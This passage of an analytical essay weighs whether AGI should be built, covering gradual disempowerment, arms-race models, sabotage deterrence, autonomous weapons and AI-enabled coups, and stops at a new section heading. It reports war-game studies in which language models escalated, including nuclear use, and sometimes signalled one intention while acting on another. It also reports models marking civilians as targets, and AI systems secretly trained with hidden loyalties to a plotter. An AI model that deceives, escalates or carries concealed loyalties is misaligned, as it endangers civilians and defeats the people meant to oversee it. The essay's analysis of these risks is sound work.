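People don't need a job to vote. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they turn out at elections. Displaced workers would be in a stronger position, since they would be most of the electorate. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but have less influence over what governments do. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law is, while AI-made media shaped what voters wanted. This is possible, but it requires much more than people losing their jobs. A majority would also have to either misunderstand its own interests for a long time or find that winning elections changes nothing.

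Legal guarantees, such as a constitutional right to a basic income, could make it harder for a government to break its promises, but courts still need people willing to enforce their rulings, or machines that will. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that law written and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for people to use. They propose AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests, which might help with that problem.

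Ownership protects people in a different way, because shareholders don't depend on the government for their dividends. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital won't preserve people's power when technology is changing fast. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Yet many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and most people would be content with that. The greater danger is that people become too weak to defend their property against those who want it.

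Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with little resistance. He thinks they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would counteract it, such as organised opposition. People also react to what they expect. A bank can collapse because its customers believe it will, and workers could revolt against AGI before it takes their jobs. Early resistance would matter a great deal, because workers who are still needed can still strike. But Jedlička predicts conflict and sudden changes of course, and he doesn't show that ordinary people would win. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate, but they doubt this would be enough, because anyone who held out would face the same competitive pressure.

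### What the harm would justify

If lost income were the only problem, a country with AI companies to tax would have a strong reason to redistribute income and little reason to give up the output that could pay for it. A country without such companies has much better grounds for opposing AGI, at least until someone makes a binding promise to share the proceeds. The loss of meaning is too uncertain, and varies too much from person to person, to justify a ban by itself, and a ban would also keep people in jobs that harm them.

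The loss of political power is a much stronger reason to slow down. Voters and workers have the most leverage while the economy still needs them, so societies should spread ownership, write guarantees into law and strengthen democratic institutions before displacement. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, similarly argues that people might find ways to adapt to these changes, but only with much more time.

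The case for not building AGI at all would need a further premise, that no reforms would hold even if people had decades to prepare. The record of the oil states doesn't establish that, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim it. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they think it is still possible to intervene and enjoy the benefits of AI. A ban on AGI might not prevent the process they describe, because it needs no sudden leap in capability. The tool AI that Aguirre recommends is meant to make workers more effective, but if enough such tools together replaced most workers, people could lose their bargaining power without anyone having built an AGI.

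## Would it give a decisive military advantage?

A government could accept that AGI would cost its people jobs and bargaining power and still decide to build it, because it feared that a rival would do so first. The argument for building first has three steps:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If better-governed states hold back, a hostile state will get that advantage instead.
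3. A better-governed state should therefore get there sooner.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that AGI would give a decisive military advantage. He compared the likely advantage with that of nuclear weapons, and thought an American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he also wants developers to slow down and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Zweibelson (Marine Corps University Press, 2026) wants the "Free World" to win the AGI race but warns that whoever wins would still face existential risks.

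### Routes to an advantage

Jim Mitre of RAND, a public policy research organisation, describes two ways AGI could change the balance of power in his testimony to the US Senate, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). It might suddenly give its first owner a "wonder weapon", or it might shift the basis of military strength more broadly, for example by making forces easier to find than to hide. His other three problems, which don't favour any particular state, are that amateurs could learn to build dangerous weapons, an AI system could escape human control, and the race to build AGI could lead to war.

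Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack. He imagines a model that can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. If it found enough flaws in an enemy's defences, a single strike might disable the enemy's networks and its ability to retaliate. But a defender can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks, and one with similar AI could find and repair the flaws first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon adds that countries might be less willing to start a war if they were unsure whether an enemy had penetrated their systems. He accepts that one side's conventional forces could gain a great deal, at least for a while, if only that side had such AI.

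AGI could also speed up weapons research and control very large numbers of drones. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so a lead in autonomous weapons might well decide a war between states without nuclear weapons. But someone still has to build the factories, test the weapons and train units to use them. Fearon thinks this requires thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, and that a brilliant design does little to settle those decisions. Mitre says that in military history, adopting a technology well has tended to matter more than discovering it. A rival faces the same delays, so they don't erase a lead by themselves, but they give the rival time to copy the weapon or counter it. Fearon also guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

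Better command is the most disputed of these routes. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) argues that machines can gather information and fire weapons, but that judgement about goals and values in war remains a human function. Lindsay defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every area, and puts the chance of it by 2041 at about zero. A military advantage wouldn't require such a system, because an army whose AI identified targets in seconds could win battles even if its generals still set the goals.

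### Nuclear weapons as an obstacle

Even an army that won every battle couldn't safely conquer a country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its army and economy relative to its enemies'. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the population of the United States, yet Fearon thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A country that AGI had made ten times richer could buy far more tanks than North Korea, but it would still risk losing cities if it invaded.

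To escape this, the country would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used, or intercept nearly every weapon after launch. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks, and hitting them all at almost the same moment. Suppose there are 100 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying all of them is then only about 37%. At 99.9% per target it rises to about 90%, which still leaves about a one-in-ten chance that something survives, perhaps a submarine with enough warheads to ruin several cities. The attacker couldn't be sure of these percentages, because nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions.

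The defender could also make the task harder by adding decoys or, if AI could find submarines at sea, by moving its own to a large lake in its territory. An enemy could likewise overwhelm a missile shield with decoys, or bypass it by smuggling a bomb into a port. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Fearon's argument is strong for AGI of roughly human ability. It is less secure for superintelligence, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, and Fearon doubts the value of trying to define one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They are right, but this does little to help the case for building first. Fearon points out that if AGI could do anything the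 laws of physics allow, no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

A false belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous too. If a government thinks a rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces, it may make them ready to launch faster or attack while it still can. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the defence analyst Karl Mueller therefore thinks that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than how close it really is.

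### Whether China would build it first

People who warn of a hostile state usually mean China. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. The Chinese government doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were, at least in public, and neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance.

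Many of those people have something to gain. Lindsay points out that fear of Chinese victory helps defence contractors sell weapons and AI companies sell their products. This is a good reason to examine the claim closely, but it doesn't make the claim false. Beijing's silence is also weak evidence that no project exists, since a government would say little about a secret one. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. DeepSeek says it aims to build AGI, but a company's ambition doesn't show that there is a national programme.

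American policy hasn't been consistent with a race either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced computer chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that these chips could produce a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its main rival buy them. Amodei opposes loosening the controls. But if controls can keep China behind, they also weaken the case for building AGI quickly, because a country can protect its lead by slowing its rival.

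Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copying or stealing the results and trying to put them to better use. The gap between the best American and Chinese models would then be a poor predictor of which country would gain more military power. The Soviet Union obtained key secrets from the Manhattan Project, and a trained AI model is a set of numbers that a spy could copy. A faster American programme might therefore speed up China's too.

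Rendall and colleagues also worry that talk of a race could start one. China might feel compelled to join if it believed the United States was racing for dominance. The prediction that a rival will build AGI anyway would then come true partly because people had acted on it.

### What a race does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, use a simple model to show why rivals might neglect safety. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

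A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team is just as happy for a rival to win when e is 0, and regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the next by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the runner-up can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. It will do this whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or in other words whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most

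s = Δ/e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 leaves an 80% chance.

As more teams join, the best two tend to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average lead is μ/(n + 1). When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the teams all choose s = μ/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. Setting μ to 1 gives these chances of disaster:

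| Teams | e = 1, capabilities unknown | e = 1, capabilities known | e = 0.5, capabilities unknown | e = 0.5, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% |

The percentages depend on the scales chosen and aren't forecasts. If μ were 0.5, so that skill mattered less compared with risk-taking, two bitter enemies who knew nothing would face a 75% chance of disaster instead of 50%. The direction of each effect matters more than the exact percentages. Risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, and, more surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that it also rises as teams learn more about each other.

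Later work complicates the result about information. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, teams that learn about their rivals may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. The difference makes sense because teams in the older model choose their safety level once, whereas firms that compete over several years need to see that their rival is still keeping to a slower pace. Secrecy therefore does not reliably make a race safer.

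The model partly supports Aschenbrenner. A leader whose advantage is greater than the enmity between the teams can be completely safe and still win. But people usually call for a race because they regard a rival's victory as a catastrophe, and that attitude makes the necessary lead so large. A careful newcomer also tends to shrink the leader's advantage, because it adds another team to the race.

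Amodei argues that caution can help a company. He says that Anthropic's safety practices have attracted recruits, and that other companies have copied practices after losing candidates to it. This may well happen, but his evidence is his own account, and he concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field. Competition could weaken safety more than this copying strengthens it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a race leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability, and diverts both human and AI labour from safety research.

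### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make that race extremely dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

One danger is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. China might not attack if it failed to see what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could keep the project secret, but the buildings and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean a very close race, leaving the United States no lead to use for safety work.

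Another danger is loss of control. Superintelligence would probably give a decisive military advantage only if it improved very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden progress would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system, and a system able to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. Even if superintelligence stayed under control, the few people in charge of it might use it to overthrow their own democracy.

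Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both sides get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These last two payoffs fit the argument only if their table lists the column player's first.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better if p is more than one in nine, or about 11%. They therefore think that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

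The result depends on Katzke and Futerman's choice of payoffs. If a state valued winning alone at 11 instead of 2, it would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would be better off holding back. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states care mainly about survival and that winning is very dangerous. A government that wanted dominance and was confident it could control a superintelligence wouldn't accept those payoffs.

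Caring about survival doesn't guarantee restraint either. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad for American survival as losing control. The United States therefore builds. An agreement would make holding back safer only if it cut the chance of China building to below 10%. The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy, so a fuller calculation could favour either building or holding back.

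The risk of war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

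Security scholars disagree about whether faster progress would make war more or less likely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's solution depends on openness, which is hard to expect from governments that believe the winner will dominate the loser.

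The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* applies less strongly to a government that expects only modest, gradual military gains from AI. Such a government could seek an advantage without giving its rivals a reason to attack immediately. It would also lose the main reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe, because it could recover from coming second.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. They propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and with physical strikes on data centres if those failed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in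 which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

If a better-governed state could disable a hostile state's AGI project, it could hold back from building AGI without letting the hostile state win. This would remove much of the case for building first, and it wouldn't require the two states to trust each other.

The main criticism is that sabotage has to happen before the decisive system exists, and nobody knows when that will be. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. An AI project offers no equally clear trigger for a response, and Mueller expects outsiders to find its progress hard to monitor precisely. A state might wait until it is too late, or strike early and start a war over an ordinary commercial product.

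It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and physical strikes on a nuclear power could lead to the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. If the developer had kept copies of its model elsewhere, destroying one data centre might delay it by only a few months. China may also not threaten sabotage at all if it wants to be a fast follower, since it would have little reason to sabotage research it hoped to steal.

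Mueller describes other ways for a state to discourage attacks on its AI projects. It could protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive by being open about its work and sharing some of the technology. A state can't easily make a convincing threat to retaliate against covert attacks if it can't tell who carried them out. Openness could calm a rival's fears, but a state trying to win the race would have to reveal how far ahead it was and perhaps give away part of its lead.

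## What would military use do to war and to political power?

AGI could make war and oppression worse even if it gave no state a decisive lead. Machines might kill the wrong people, crises might escalate before anyone could stop them, and rulers might no longer need soldiers and police who are willing to obey. Much simpler software could cause some of these harms. Those harms are reasons to restrict particular weapons or practices, and a ban on AGI would do little to prevent them.

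### Autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", according to Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024). A person still decides to switch the weapon on. A self-aiming rifle, an example from *Warfare* (2026), doesn't count if a soldier has to choose the target.

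Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. Ships, for example, carry guns that shoot down missiles arriving too fast for a crew to react. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that these guns cause less concern than weapons that target people because they can look for very distinct markers and their targets may have nobody aboard.

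Weapons that find and kill people on their own may already exist. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones wouldn't have needed AGI. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, drones in Ukraine often recognise targets with a small vision model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

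The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody may be responsible for the deaths that autonomous weapons cause. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes make mistakes, its commander could neither predict nor control that choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. If a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, armies shouldn't use such weapons.

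The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for releasing a weapon he couldn't predict, just as he would be for laying mines on a path to a school. This works well for weapons whose general behaviour people understand, but less well for an AGI that planned its own operations, because it would make choices as a junior officer does and a mine doesn't. The problem of responsibility would get harder as the system's intelligence became more general.

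### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually do this better than people. A robot doesn't fear for its life, so it can wait to see whether a stranger is armed. It also won't take revenge for a dead friend. Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

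A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per strike can still lead to more mistakes in total if the army makes more strikes. If soldiers get 10% of their targets wrong and make 100 strikes, they hit 10 wrong targets. If a machine halves the error rate but lets the army make 1,000 strikes, the army hits 50 wrong targets.

Reports from Gaza suggest this worry is realistic. UPI's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* (2024) describes claims by Israeli intelligence sources that a system called Lavender listed tens of thousands of people as possible targets, with errors in about 10% of cases. One source said he spent 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is only a database and that its analysts must examine each target independently. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* calls the facts contentious, but concludes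 that the evidence points to the military using AI more for speed than for accuracy. A person was formally involved in each of these decisions, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have applied.

People can also make terrible mistakes with old information. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites Iran's claim that the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that American forces missed a note identifying the building as a school, and describes a target database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual updates. Better software might have caught the note, but American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, a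 pace that leaves little time for checking.

Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, later tested whether commercial models would recognise the school. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes three sets of tests on models from eight companies:

- In nearly 400 simulations, the researchers asked models to find military targets in drone images that contained civilians and civilian infrastructure.
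- They also showed models synthetic scenes before and after strikes. Many models went on marking civilians as targets after it was clear that the strikes were wounding or killing them.
- They asked each model 32 times to pick out military objectives in real satellite images of the Minab area. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose the school 22 times, and OpenAI's models never did.

Caution, rather than better image recognition, probably explains part of OpenAI's perfect score, because three of its models chose the school 9, 11 and 13 times when the researchers changed the instructions. Other figures from the study also mix willingness with accuracy. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of its responses to satellite images, compared with 6% for a model that Anthropic released a year earlier. The 92% would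 include responses that correctly identified a tank.

The study shows that these models are unreliable and that their safeguards against this use are weak. It doesn't show how often an army using AI would hit a school, because Vals left out legal checks and human review and had no access to the versions built for governments. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point and said the uses in the study broke the company's rules. Neither news report mentions human analysts looking at the same images, a comparison that is necessary to test Arkin's argument.

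The risk of mistaken identity is therefore a strong objection to using today's models for targeting, but a weak one to AGI, because AGI might identify targets more accurately than a tired soldier. But general models change who can build weapons. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that some models can do tasks that once required scarce experts, in fields such as locating people from fragments of information and engineering drones to hit moving targets.

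### Escalation

AI could also make wars more likely or harder to stop. A government that can send machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, so it may go to war over smaller disputes. If one side's software recommends a strike within seconds, the other side has less time to find out whether an incident was an accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told Voice of America that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start a war.

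War games give some evidence of what language models would recommend. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, simulated a world of eight fictional nations, each run by a copy of the same model. On each of 14 turns, the nations chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games started with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others started in peace. All five models tested tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

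Those models are now old, but Kenneth Payne of King's College London found something similar with newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned skilfully about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled one intention and acted on another. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in nearly every game, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to give way.

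Neither study shows that an AI adviser would start a nuclear war. Nothing real is at stake in a game, and a model may treat the exercise as fiction, in which crises usually get worse. Twenty-one games between three models is also a small sample, and the results depend heavily on the rules. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in Payne's open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. That sensitivity is a good reason not to trust such a model in a real crisis, because nobody could test every way of describing one.

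Counting escalation can also miss other harms, because a model could keep a war limited and still fight it illegally. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) instead measures how often models in simulated conflicts choose civilian or dual-use targets, and how many civilian deaths they tolerate.

None of this requires AGI, since an army could ask today's models for advice. Greater intelligence might make models more cautious if poor judgement were the cause, but Payne's models already reasoned well about strategy, and that didn't make them cautious.

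### Nuclear deterrence

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, although destroying all of them in a first strike would remain extremely hard. A false alarm from an AI system could also start a war that nobody wanted.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles after satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. A better system would give fewer such alarms, but even an excellent one is hard to trust when real attacks are very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and that a system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only

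0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%.

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 50%. A machine that launched automatically at an alarm would therefore still have a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. But the improvement would be very useful to a human officer, who could wait for radar to confirm the alarm.

Automation can also strengthen deterrence. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. An enemy that knows about such a system gains nothing by striking the capital first, and leaders who trust the system have less reason to launch in a hurry. But the threat is convincing because nobody can easily call it off, and a malfunction would be so dangerous for the same reason. Perimeter dates from the 1980s, so this dilemma doesn't depend on AGI either.

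Governments can keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons without giving up AI elsewhere. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control those decisions. Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The declaration does not commit them to any particular safeguard.

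### Coups and repression

General intelligence matters much more to the danger that someone will seize or keep power illegally within a country. Such a person needs others to carry out orders, and they may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, but elite troops wouldn't storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. They describe three dangers. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company or a government might train systems to have a hidden loyalty, and those systems might then spread through the army undetected. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use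 it to overpower the rest of the state.

Machines would also make a coup plot easier to hide. If a coup needs 50 officers and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody reports it is about 36%. If obedient machines reduce the number of officers needed to five, that chance rises to about 90%.

Repression needs staff as well. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers, or roughly one person for every 60 inhabitants. Even so, they couldn't read everything that people wrote or listen to every conversation. AI could come much closer, and a narrow system would be enough to sort messages by political opinion or steer an armed drone into a crowd. Replacing the generals, engineers and administrators who keep a regime running would take something much closer to AGI. If AI did replace them, people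 would find it harder to revolt, as well as losing the bargaining power that comes from being able to strike.

Human refusal has never been a reliable check, though. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other units attacked the protesters. Many coups have succeeded with a few thousand soldiers because everyone else stayed at home. These cases show that the check sometimes fails, but a ruler with machine soldiers would never face it.

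A more promising objection is that power would remain divided. Courts, regional governments, rival companies and different parts of the army might all have advanced AI, and a plotter would still need factories to make enough robots. These obstacles make Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's third danger less likely as long as no group gets far ahead. They protect less against secret loyalties, because the same compromised model could run in many of those institutions.

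Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments and companies to adopt rules requiring this, and to have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. An AI soldier that refused to fire on a parliament would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide. However, it would have to judge which orders were legal, perhaps in a disputed election when both sides claimed to be the government. People who fear losing control of AI want systems that accept correction. A system could do that and still refuse to help with a coup, as long as it never resisted being shut down. But a plotter who controlled the system's training could train it not to refuse.

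An AGI perfectly aligned with the wrong person could make a coup possible, so technical progress on control doesn't remove the danger. The risk of a coup is therefore the strongest military argument against AGI in particular, but it supports limits on who may control AGI more directly than it supports a complete ban.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy permits autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review many new systems, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability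 haven't passed. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess risks to civilians.

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic over how it could use Claude. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) explains that the company didn't reject autonomous weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but said that present models weren't reliable enough. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in court. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV says that defence platforms no longer use Anthropic's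 models, apart from some intelligence uses, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed to supply the Pentagon at the classified level.

According to Transformer, OpenAI says people will stay in control of weapons that use its models "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the directive doesn't require anyone to approve each strike, this promise adds little to existing policy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting even when a person supervises it, and that the argument over company red lines distracts from this more basic problem. Her criticism also applies to the support systems Anthropic was willing to supply. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that American forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and that adoption has far outpaced testing.

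A company's red line is a weak safeguard, because the army can buy from a competitor. But the dispute made public what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do.

### International rules

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement, covering a description of the weapons, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide what form human control takes.

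The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly urged states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. But when the conference ended on 21 November, countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

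Support for voluntary rules has fallen too. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed.

The United States and China may have reached a narrower understanding. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, so his account is the only public evidence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without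 a person. The first version would require human involvement in every choice of target, while the second would allow one officer to approve an invasion and leave all the targets to machines.

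## Are the expected benefits real, and do they need general intelligence?

People who accept that AGI could cause coups, wars and unemployment may still want it built, because they expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. These expected benefits support building AGI only if they are realistic and if less dangerous systems couldn't deliver most of them nearly as soon.

### Decades of medicine in a few years

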